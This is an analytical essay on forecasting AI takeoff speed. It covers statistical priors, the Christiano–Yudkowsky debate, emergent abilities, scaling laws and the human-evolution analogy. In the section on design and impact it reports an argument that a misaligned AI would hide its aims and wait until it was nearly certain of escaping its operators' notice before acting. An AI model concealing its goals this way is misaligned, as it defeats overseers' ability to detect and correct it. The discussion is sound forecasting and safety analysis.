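Takeoff lies beyond the end of the data, where the choice of prior has its largest effect. Suppose an index of AI ability stood at exactly 100 in 2020 and 110 in 2025. With a Brownian prior, the best forecast for 2030 is 110, because the index is as likely to fall as to rise. With integrated Brownian motion and no initial opinion about the slope, the forecast is 120, because slopes tend to persist. With a Gaussian process centred on 100 and a length scale of two years, the forecast is about 100.

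All of these priors give a true jump a probability of zero, and as Norton notes, no evidence can raise a probability from zero. A Brownian prior also makes a climb steep enough to pass for a jump very unlikely. If the standard deviation of yearly changes is one point, it gives less than one chance in a million to a change of five points within a year. A person who adopted this prior for mathematical convenience would be practically certain that nothing abrupt was coming, without having looked at any AI system. To take abrupt change seriously, they would need something like a jump process, in which a value stays constant for random periods and then moves all at once, and they would have to choose how often it moves.

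A smooth forecast does not always mean that the forecaster expects smooth change. Suppose a forecaster is sure that some quantity will jump once from 0 to 10 during the next decade, and thinks every moment is equally likely. The average forecast is then 1 after one year, 5 after five years and 9 after nine. It rises in a straight line, although the quantity itself is only ever 0 or 10. Someone who expects a hard takeoff at an unknown date could therefore publish the same gradually rising average as someone who expects a slow one.

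### Learning the frequency of jumps

A person can also leave the frequency of jumps open and learn it from the record. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance q of containing a jump, and all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally probable to begin with. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. After seeing n quiet years, the person weights each value of q by that amount and takes the average, which gives:

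chance of a jump next year = 1/(n + 2)

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which gives more weight to values of q near 0 and 1. He wanted a rule that gives the same result however one expresses the unknown quantity. With his prior, the chance of a jump next year is 0.5/(n + 1).

Before any data, the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior both give a one-half chance of a jump next year. After five years without a jump, the uniform prior gives 14% and Jeffreys' prior gives 8%. After fifty, they give 1.9% and 1.0%. The first figure is still about twice the second, which could matter when the harm from a jump is very large, but a jump next year is now unlikely under either prior.

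The record also helps with the problem of how to divide up the possibilities. With a uniform prior and no data, someone who treats a decade as one interval gives a 50% chance to a jump within it, while someone who treats it as ten separate years with a common unknown rate gives 10/11, or 91%. Neither can justify their choice of interval from ignorance alone. But after fifty years without a jump, they nearly agree. The first person has seen five quiet decades and gives the next one a 14% chance of a jump, while the second has seen fifty quiet years and gives it 16%.

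However, a record without jumps is reassuring only about the near future. Under the uniform prior, after fifty such years, the chance of at least one jump in the next fifty is still almost exactly one half.

The calculation also depends on q staying the same from year to year, which believers in hard takeoff deny. If AI systems that can improve themselves behave differently from everything before them, we can learn little from the quiet years before they appear about the years after. One could also put a prior on the strength of self-improvement, but that prior would need its own justification.

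### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that if all possible functions are equally likely, no method of learning from data predicts unseen cases better on average than any other. This result, one of machine learning's no-free-lunch theorems, seems to show that no preference for smooth curves could be justified.

If all possible histories are equally likely, a run of quiet years is no evidence that the next year will be quiet. Suppose each year is either quiet (0) or contains a jump (1), and all sixteen possible sequences of four years are equally likely. If the first three years are quiet, only 0000 and 0001 remain, so the chance of a jump in the fourth year is one half. After fifty quiet years, it would still be one half. Someone who always expects things to go on as before will do no better, on average, than someone who always expects a change.

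A uniform prior on the yearly rate, q, gave 1.9% for the same record. Wolpert's assumption spreads equal chances over complete histories instead of over values of q. Both look like indifference, but a person can learn from fifty quiet years only with the prior on q.

The assumption becomes stranger when a quantity can take more than two values. Suppose it has 100 possible levels each year and every history is equally likely. The chance that next year's level will be within one step of this year's is only about 3%, and jagged curves vastly outnumber smooth ones. Anyone who concluded from this that ignorance favours abrupt change would also have to stop learning from experience. Neither Yudkowsky's appeal to human evolution nor Christiano's appeal to steady industrial progress could then count as evidence.

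The theorem applies to an imaginary world in which the past has no connection with the future. Everyday experience suggests that ours is different, so the theorem doesn't show that smooth extrapolation fails in practice. It does imply that a method can beat guesswork only when its assumptions suit the process being predicted. A smoothness prior can therefore do better than guessing only if enough real processes are smooth.

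### Smoothness as something people have learned

The actual world has many mechanisms that keep change gradual. Water in a kettle cannot gain heat faster than the element supplies it. National output adds up the work of millions of people, so one firm's sudden success barely changes the total. People who assume smoothness in such cases usually predict well, and they can often explain why. This is the best defence of a smoothness prior, and it rests entirely on evidence about the world. By Hume's standard it is circular, since it trusts past experience, but so is every other reason for expecting anything.

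Norton defends a general view of this kind in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that when an appeal to simplicity leads people to the truth, it stands in for background facts they haven't stated. A walker who finds one line of left and right footprints on a beach concludes that a single bird made them, apparently because this is the simplest explanation. Further along, where many tracks cross, the simplest explanation would still be a single bird, but the walker infers a flock. In both cases the walker relies on knowing that birds usually have two legs and often gather in flocks.

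Norton applies the same reasoning to curves. Smoothing makes sense when the data consist of a true curve plus random error. He gives the density of prime numbers as an example of data with no such curve and error behind them. Four of the numbers up to 10 are prime, a density of 0.4. One can fit a smooth curve to these densities up to 100, but the scattered points are exact and the curve is only an approximation. If a record of AI progress has bumps, a forecaster has to find out whether they are measurement errors or real changes in pace, and decide whether ability, cost or economic output should be smooth.

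Some philosophers think Norton goes too far. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* cites Thomas Kelly's suggestion that the natural way to challenge him is with cases where people seem to reason well without any relevant background knowledge. A sealed box with a dial and a needle might be such a case, since most people would expect a small turn of the dial to move the needle a little.

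But they have used many dials before, like the bather in the unfamiliar shower. If the box were labelled "smoke alarm", they would expect the needle to stay still for most of the turn and then move suddenly. The contents would still be hidden, but one piece of background knowledge would have reversed their default expectation.

Past cases support a default only while nobody has a reason to think the new case is unusual. Someone who knows only that AI is a technology should start with how often technologies have jumped, as AI Impacts did.

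Yudkowsky thinks AI is more like the smoke alarm. He himself compares it to a nuclear pile, which does very little until it reaches a threshold. The physicists who built the first pile did not need a default about smooth or abrupt change, because they understood the chain reaction well enough to calculate roughly where the threshold would be.

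## What is supposed to be smooth

People arguing about AI takeoff use "smooth" for at least four different claims. They may mean that a quantity changes without jumping, that it stays on its past trend, that it changes slowly in calendar time, or that it changes slowly enough for people to respond. The first nuclear pile was smooth in the first sense but not the second. As it went critical, its output passed through every level between its old value and its new one, but anyone who had extrapolated from the weak output of earlier experiments would have been badly wrong.

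Each of these can be true when the others are false. After years of slow progress, an AI could go from human level to far beyond it in one week through thousands of tiny improvements. Its ability would never jump, but it would depart from its earlier trend, and no government could respond in time. A takeoff could also last thirty years and consist of three unexpected leaps, each of which puts millions of people out of work within a month. It would be slow in calendar time but not smooth in any of the other senses. And people might keep up with a takeoff that lasted six months and broke the trend repeatedly, if they had AI tools good enough to test each new system before the next one appeared.

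AI progress can stay on trend and still be very disruptive. In 2021 Christiano described AI that makes research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after three. A company's systems might double in ability with each release, with the first doubling taking twelve months and each later one taking half as long as the one before. Ten doublings would then take just under two years, and the last five would take about three weeks. Anyone who knew the pattern could predict the date of every release, but ability would still rise in large steps and eventually far too quickly for people to respond.

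If the company made small improvements all the time instead of occasional releases, growth would be continuous, on trend and just as fast. This is hyperbolic growth, which Christiano counts as continuous change. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of past progress, so whether this growth also counts as one depends on how a reviewer extends the earlier record. The reviewer would find an enormous discontinuity in the last three weeks if they assumed a constant doubling time, but none if they had noticed the shrinking intervals.

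It also matters whether the curve describes one system's learning or progress from one system to the next. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to a common reading of his view, that single systems will leap ahead as they learn. He thinks it matters more that developers will try many designs, each with its own curve, and that some of the curves will be very steep just after a system starts working. He compares this to the change in quality of Google's search engine between when it didn't work and when it worked a little. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had no massive jump in its learning curve, but its developers had rebuilt AlphaGo's architecture, and the new system learned much faster. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than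 the previous one. Soares could therefore be right that each learning curve is continuous even if there is a large discontinuity in Grace's sense.

### From design to impact

In arguing for slow takeoff, Christiano infers one kind of smoothness from another. He claims that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and infers that the slightly worse AI would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Yudkowsky thought the second claim did not follow from the first.

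The two claims are linked by a chain from design to capability to impact. A design is the set of ideas, code and hardware that goes into a system. Its capability is what the system can do, and its impact is what changes in the world as a result. Suppose a finished system needs twenty ideas and an earlier one has nineteen of them, or 95%. If every idea adds the same amount, the earlier system has 95% of the capability. If every idea doubles what the system can do, it has half. If the system doesn't work without the missing idea, it has none. We can't tell which of these is true by counting the ideas, and the same uncertainty applies between capability and impact.

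Yudkowsky said there were many cases in startups and world history where having 95% of the technology had not produced even 10% of the impact, and that he had trouble thinking of a clear case where it had.

The Wright Flyer supports him on capability. Earlier gliders contained much of the same technology but could not take off and keep flying under their own power, so a few additions produced a new ability. However, the first flight, in December 1903, lasted twelve seconds and had very little impact by itself. Christiano pointed out that aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they became important, and that flying became more like an industry as they improved.

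Bitcoin is a less clear case. Yudkowsky asked which earlier paper had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led, a year before Bitcoin, to a currency with a tenth as many transactions. Even if there was no such rival, Bitcoin's own use grew from almost nothing over several years. The lack of a rival shows that a design's impact isn't proportional to how many of the ideas it contains, but total impact can still rise gradually if the successful design starts small. Yudkowsky's explanation for the missing rival was that a slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been just as illegal, while Bitcoin was different enough to get past the regulators.

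Regulation can also keep impact low while capability improves. By Yudkowsky's account, people could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. An AI that designed one in an hour would barely get people vaccinated any sooner.

Yudkowsky's example of concealment is harder for Christiano. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with aims its operators would oppose would do nothing if it could hide only 95% of what its actions meant, because it would not want to be caught. If it were very sure of hiding everything, it would act. Suppose it would lose fifty times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. The break-even point is then about a 98% chance of escaping notice, so it should wait at 95% and act at 99%. An improvement of only four percentage points in its ability to hide would completely change its behaviour.

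Christiano replied that he had no strong view about whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the technology. His main claim was that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as a world-ending system, whatever that thing is. If the world-ending system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the earlier system would have done it first.

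This is a better argument than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because it compares what systems can do without assuming anything about how many ideas they share. But it doesn't fully deal with concealment. The earlier AI in that example can do nearly the same thing as the later one but chooses not to, so its behaviour gives no warning. Operators would have to test how well it could hide, which is much harder than watching what it does.

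Christiano's argument also requires the earlier system to arrive years before the later one. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this. Yudkowsky readily granted that an AI capable of 95% concealment would come before one capable of full concealment, "albeit perhaps only 2 hours earlier". Christiano expects a longer interval because of his beliefs about investment and competition.

### What goes on the vertical axis

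When Christiano suggested comparing the rate of AI progress in different years, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano proposed tracking how much computing a given task takes, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of resources. Yudkowsky thought the amount of computing would be interesting to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important.

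They had the same difficulty with AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought that a very small amount of new technology, relative to earlier AI, had broken the trend in playing strength. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. A stone is a traditional unit of strength based on the head start given to a weaker player. He estimated that the first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the programs of four years earlier, and that one of those stones came from extra computing. That is close to the old trend.

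The version DeepMind published in 2017 was much further ahead. Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. If programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, this was sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. Some of the gain came from better hardware, and he thought that games between versions of the same program exaggerated the rest. He first estimated that the program was five or six years ahead, but settled on about ten.

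Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of Go skill because he worried that somebody could search possible measures in hindsight for one that made AlphaGo seem predictable. This is a reasonable worry about any argument from smooth graphs, but Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

Even a steady rise in Elo changes who wins fairly quickly. A program rated 400 points below a human champion has an expected score of about 9% against them, and one rated 400 points above has an expected score of about 91%. A program gaining 200 points a year would go from one to the other in four years. The best player in the world is either a human or a machine, so on that measure the change must be a jump.

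Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a system gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result, then it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of getting a step right | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task | Average step of first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | almost 0 | 5th |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 10th |
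| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 13% | 50th |

On single steps, progress appears to slow down, with a gain of 0.10 followed by one of 0.08. On the 20-step task it speeds up, from 1% to 12% to 67%. On the 100-step task, there is almost no progress until the last row. All the columns describe the same three systems, and which column matters depends on the work needed. Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considered almost worthless economically.

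A real system might notice and correct its mistakes, in which case the formula would underestimate its chances. But the ability to correct mistakes could improve gradually too, and success on long tasks could still rise steeply.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This kind of arithmetic was central to an argument about language models that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones do much better.

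Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Scoring the same model outputs differently could make the jump disappear. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit for an answer that is almost right.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A gentler measure than exact match is cross-entropy loss, which for each token equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If every token in a 20-token answer has the same loss L, the model's chance of getting the whole answer right is:

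e^(−20L)

Suppose that L halves with each tenfold increase in computing, so that four successive models have losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their chances of answering a question correctly are 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%. On a twenty-question test, the two weakest models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the third, even though the loss fell along a straight line on a log-log plot.

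Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better but that he saw no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". He explains convincingly how a gradual change inside a model can produce an abrupt change in its scores. But the abrupt change is still real to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, in which case the correct lines are of little use to its owner.

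The explanation helps forecasters more than it helps anyone hoping for gradual effects. In the example, someone who knew the trend in the loss and the length of the answers could have predicted the rise in exact-match scores, but the rise would have been just as steep.

Other jumps may remain after a change of metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result establishes that some thresholds lie in the model and not in the scoring, but one problem can't show how common such thresholds are. A test that mixed easy and hard versions of the problem might also show gradual improvement as networks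 gained layers.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that continuous metrics remove some jumps but not all. A smooth average can also hide a jump, because the results of training runs that start from different random values sometimes fall into two separate groups. Suppose one run in ten learns a skill at a small size, five in ten at a medium size, and nine in ten at a large size. The average success rate rises steadily from 10% to 50% to 90%, although each model either has the skill or lacks it.

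### Predicting performance from scale

More recent work has concentrated on what researchers can predict. They have had considerable success with pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text during its initial training, which falls quite reliably as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Their record is much less consistent for the downstream tasks users care about, such as answering questions or writing code.

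Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved predictably as loss fell, roughly along a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, was too noisy to predict, showed no trend, or improved in a breakthrough that is hard to extrapolate. Only the breakthroughs resemble emergent abilities, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of tasks have sudden jumps.

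The same task could also behave differently in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found different trends in three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's results rose and fell with scale while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had trained and tested their models differently, and their tests offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models appeared to have no trend only because they covered too narrow a range of losses.

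The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering test, a training dataset that looked better when loss was measured on web text looked worse when it was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, which might share unknown biases, and they think better methods could make forecasts more reliable. Their finding concerns current practice, so it doesn't prove that downstream performance is inherently unpredictable.

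*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that downstream performance is still hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics, although the choice of metric can ease the problem of emergence. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) agrees, but also describes a more encouraging 2025 result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size and architecture, provided that the training data stays the same.

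That proviso is important, and the correspondence has exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that in machine translation the loss can keep falling while measures of translation quality get worse, and that models with identical losses can perform quite differently. It also cites work that predicts accuracy directly from training compute, using a formula with only two adjustable numbers. This works when models already score above chance, so it doesn't predict when they will first begin to succeed, which is what someone worried about a surprise would most want to know.

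Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training a model to follow instructions can substantially change its downstream performance while pretraining compute stays the same. On a graph of performance against pretraining compute, the improvement would look like a vertical jump, even if it took many months of gradual work.

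### Choosing the variable before the forecast

Suppose one generation of AI systems gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time, and the next generation does so 90% of the time. Three people forecast the generation after that, all assuming that progress will continue smoothly.

Alice sees that the error rate has halved from 20% to 10% and predicts that it will halve again to 5%, which would mean the new systems complete 36% of tasks. Bob sees that the completion rate has risen by 11 percentage points, from 1% to 12%, and predicts the same rise again, to 23%. Carol sees that the completion rate has grown more than tenfold and expects the same growth factor again, which gives an impossible 128%.

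All three apply a smoothness prior to the same record, but they disagree because they apply it to different variables. A smoothness prior yields no prediction until someone specifies the variable. Carol's forecast also shows that a choice of variable can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI, since a percentage of completed tasks can't keep growing by a constant factor.

Forecasters also have to agree on whether they expect progress to be smooth over time or relative to research spending, since progress that is smooth per dollar can still be sudden if spending jumps. Christiano expected progress in Go to look regular after accounting for research spending, so a sudden gain in calendar time might only reflect the arrival of DeepMind's large team in a field previously led by small groups. He said his view of AI would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1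 trillion in a single year.

In the same conversation, Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive as AI approached what Yudkowsky calls the real core of generality. Yudkowsky asked whether transformers had made those graphs jump, and Christiano thought they hadn't jumped much. Yudkowsky then said that the decisive technology might at first bring no big improvement on existing tasks but do much better on tasks few people were paying attention to.

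This makes his own prediction hard to test in advance, but he is right that a smooth loss curve doesn't settle the question. Christiano's prediction is about usefulness and world output over calendar time. To support it with the steady fall in loss, Christiano would have to show that loss predicts success at economically important work, and that this success raises output without first passing some threshold in regulation or in the AI's incentives.

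## What human evolution shows about the unknown mechanism

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago. Only a little over 1% of the letters differ where their DNA lines up, though the figure is higher if one includes stretches found in only one of the species. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, and the two share most of their anatomy. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, fish for termites with twigs and learn such skills from one another, while humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon.

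Human evolution is the most direct evidence about how general intelligence develops, because as far as anyone knows, no other intelligence as general as ours has arisen. Comparing living species makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the species in between have died out. *Homo erectus*, with a brain about two-thirds the size of ours, made stone hand-axes for more than a million years with little change. People with brains like ours then lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and getting from farming to nuclear reactors took only about 10,000 more. Much of the difference in what humans and chimpanzees can do therefore appeared after human brains had reached roughly their present form.

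### Yudkowsky's inference

Our distant ancestors didn't need the physics, chemistry and metallurgy required to build a reactor, so natural selection can't have prepared the brain for each subject separately. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that selection for chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people produced a brain that could also learn these subjects. Selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many since the split from chimpanzees. Yet those few were enough to produce this broader ability, which Yudkowsky describes as "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

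He concludes that the design space, the range of possible ways to build a mind, contains small changes that bring very large and general gains. The argument is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't show whether AI development will come across such a change, because that depends on the path development takes.

Yudkowsky agrees that generality should follow a somewhat different curve when developers are aiming for it. He pointed out that GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, already handled a wide range of tasks with designs much simpler than a chimpanzee's brain, though he thought their abilities were shallow. He also accepts that people might build other things before anything like a human. But he objects that a slow takeoff requires AI developers to miss the core that generalises widely while finding weaker methods that are useful enough to double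 the world economy over four years.

That may be a lot to ask, but we can't judge how much from the human case. That depends on which designs developers try first and how much use people can make of the weaker ones, and neither factor applied to evolution.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for technology or science. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at both, or at accumulating culture, without natural selection favouring those changes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by Richard Ngo, quotes two further reasons why selection might not have favoured them. Intelligence is extremely good for groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Selection also doesn't favour skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants,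 so a skill it had not favoured may suddenly become useful when circumstances change.

AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find simple but powerful changes early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. Christiano therefore expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be very different from a real one, because its developers will have built it to do valuable work.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, posting as Rohin, gives the analogy of a physicist who has never studied abstract algebra and takes it up to understand general relativity. The physicist learns algebra much faster than a beginner would, so his ability in it jumps while his ability in physics rises steadily. The jump happens because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before, and it would be a mistake to conclude that ability in algebra always jumps.

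AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the whole hominid family. Evolution rewarded short-term physical and social success, and the reviewers find it unclear whether humans improved unusually much on earlier hominids by that standard. They infer that someone who selected for human-like success could produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. Nobody has tested this prediction of Christiano's story, so it can't serve as evidence for the story.

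The reviewers also question whether individual humans are so much more intelligent than apes. The advantage may lie mostly in groups, which can use language to share and keep what their members discover. The long delay before farming fits this explanation, since the same kind of brain achieved far more once there was more knowledge to inherit. This explanation would also make the leap less relevant to AI. Language models learn from a huge written record, so they get much of humanity's accumulated knowledge early in their development, when they are still weak in other respects.

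Culture could have a threshold of its own, however. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland which suggests that culture becomes much more useful as people copy one another more accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy this is 10, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A small improvement in copying could therefore let a group keep skills long enough to build on them. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others. A group might be able to teach fishing long before it can teach house-building, and the number of skills it can keep would then rise gradually even though each skill has a sharp threshold. Ngo thought this was a good point but added that accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

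### How far the leap can change a forecast

In discussing the human case, Christiano wrote that the prior probability of his story "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". He called this point "a little bit more precise and Bayesian".

A small model shows what this means. Call intelligence lumpy if small changes would bring sudden, large gains to any builder, whatever the builder was selecting for. Give lumpiness a prior of 0.10. Give Christiano's story, that the leap came from evolution's neglect of general usefulness, an independent prior of s. Assume that the leap happens if either is true and otherwise doesn't. Bayes' theorem then gives:

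P(lumpy | leap) = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × s)

The total probability of a leap is the 0.10 chance that intelligence is lumpy plus the chance that it isn't lumpy but Christiano's story is true.

| Prior of Christiano's story (s) | Probability of lumpiness after the leap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 |

In this model, the leap is certain if intelligence is lumpy and has probability s if it isn't. Learning that the leap happened therefore multiplies the odds of lumpiness by 1/s, which is the limit Christiano described. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 9 if s is 0.5, or to 20 to 9 if s is 0.05.

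Pope goes further than Christiano in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI capabilities modelled on the human one, and Pope argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. One plausible reason is that most of what an animal learns dies with it, so learning could not build up across generations until there was culture. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a trained network and keep training it. But the human leap would be no evidence at all only if s were 1, and it is hard to be that certain of any account of human origins.

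Yudkowsky thinks s should be low. He replied that theories that explain away "the few contradictory datapoints we have" often don't have very good priors. This is sound advice, because people can defend any belief if they are allowed to invent an excuse for each case that contradicts it.

Christiano's story is more than an excuse, though, because biologists had reasons to believe much of it before anyone worried about AI. They knew that natural selection selects for reproduction, not specifically for technology. Breeders also turned wolves into lapdogs and a wild grass into maize in a tiny fraction of the time since humans and chimpanzees split, which suggests that natural selection often leaves room for large gains in traits it doesn't select for. It is less certain that general intelligence is such a trait, but 0.05 seems too low.

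The model also favors Christiano because it is set up as if his story guaranteed a leap. He claims only that we "should not be surprised" if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at technology. Suppose his story has a prior of 0.5 but produces a leap as abrupt as ours only one time in five. The probability of a leap without lumpiness is then 0.1, and the leap raises the probability of lumpiness to 0.53 instead of 0.18. If lumpiness by itself also produces such a leap only one time in five, that probability falls to 0.24. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how probable the leap is under each account, as well as how probable each account is.

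The result also depends on the starting figure of 0.10. In the original model, someone who gave both lumpiness and Christiano's story a prior of 0.5 would end at 0.67.

Only a species that has become intelligent can ask how it happened. Because of this selection effect, our existence is weak evidence about how often evolution produces minds like ours. The abruptness of the change is better evidence, because we could have found ourselves among many surviving relatives with partly developed technology.

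### Whether AI developers will miss things too

Ngo tests Christiano's reply with two questions. The first is whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, which he thought 50% likely. The second is whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he thought 30% likely.

One commenter pointed out that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, his reply has only a 15% chance of being right. The commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that this was an argument about an argument about an argument. At each level he became less confident that they were discussing the right thing, so by the fourth level there was little room to change his mind about the original question.

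Rohin thought the answer to the first question supported the opposite conclusion, since simple changes must have been possible for humans to exist, and that sounds like a reason to expect a leap. Ngo then clarified his meaning with a thought experiment. If people bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seemed closest to building a technological civilisation, would the monkeys improve much more steadily than our ancestors did? Rohin expected they would, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards no.

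If the monkeys improved steadily, the human leap would mostly reflect what evolution had not been selecting for. If they also made a leap, the cause would lie in how intelligence works, and AI developers might encounter it too.

Nobody will run that experiment, so Ngo looked for indirect evidence in the lack of advanced culture among other animals. He gave 40% to the explanation that the skills needed for such culture aren't useful until an animal's other abilities are nearly human, and 15% to the explanation that they are too complex to acquire before then. Both suggest that AI could improve abruptly once it had the prerequisites. He gave the remaining 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection hadn't favoured the skills. The split is nearly even, at 55% to 45%, and Ngo called his estimates very rough.

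Ngo's second question may be more important, because a clear target doesn't help developers who don't see how to reach it. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

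If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, finding it can cause a larger jump in ability. Suppose a system's ability rises in proportion to computing power up to 100 units, then stops until someone has the missing idea. Ability can then rise tenfold almost at once if researchers find the idea when they have 1,000 units, or a hundredfold if they have 10,000. Ngo was unsure whether AI works like this or whether extra computing power makes up for missing ideas, which would smooth progress. His best guess was that ideas had once substituted for computing power but that researchers now mainly used them to make use of more of it.

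Developers also train a network for usefulness only indirectly. They choose a task they can measure, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to do it better. Any broader skills they hope will follow, as they hoped with GPT-3, are side effects of the training, much as science was a side effect of human evolution, so Ngo thinks they could appear just as suddenly.

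Christiano had already conceded that something similar often happens while a single network is training, but denied that it happens to the field as a whole. Companies compare finished systems by their usefulness and keep what works. Rohin made much the same point. His argument was that evolution "wasn't trying, not that it was dumb", and he thought even developers as clumsy as evolution would make fairly continuous progress if they kept judging systems by their usefulness.

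This seems right about gains that developers can reach by small, visible improvements. It doesn't cover a method that performs badly until several parts are in place, because companies judging by usefulness would abandon it too soon. But Ngo mentions an advantage that AI has over animals. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, while an AI system can earn money even when it is still bad at parts of a job, because people can make up for what it lacks.

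### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks companies are working on the wrong kind of method. *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, which starts out random and learns to see, speak and reason. The instructions for building it have to fit into a rather small genome. Humans have also used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, without any change to its design.

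Byrnes believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means the ability to figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects a more brain-like kind of AI to get there with a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He expects no more than about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time between the first impressive system and superintelligence, and possibly almost none of either. The lower end of that range would be a hard takeoff, even if the AI did not improve itself. He guesses it is 5 to 25 years away.

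The usual objection is that developers would already have used every easy gain, such as faster chips or larger networks, to make up for weaknesses in earlier systems. AI Impacts says this about hardware. Byrnes replies that it can't be true of every ingredient. For takeoff to be slow, he argues, something must be hard enough to hold progress back for years while still letting AI become impressive without it, and he can't think what that would be.

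Commenters suggested two candidates for the mechanism. The first is efficiency. Early versions of the new method might need a thousand times as much computing power as later ones, so someone with a large cluster could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The second is that the core might consist of, say, twenty separate ideas, each hard to find. One commenter said that a 30-page guide could also explain the core of today's language models, yet they took many years to develop. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post arguing that the long run of improvements to language models, so far as it is real, comes from their dependence on data and computing power and wouldn't carry over to brain-like AI.

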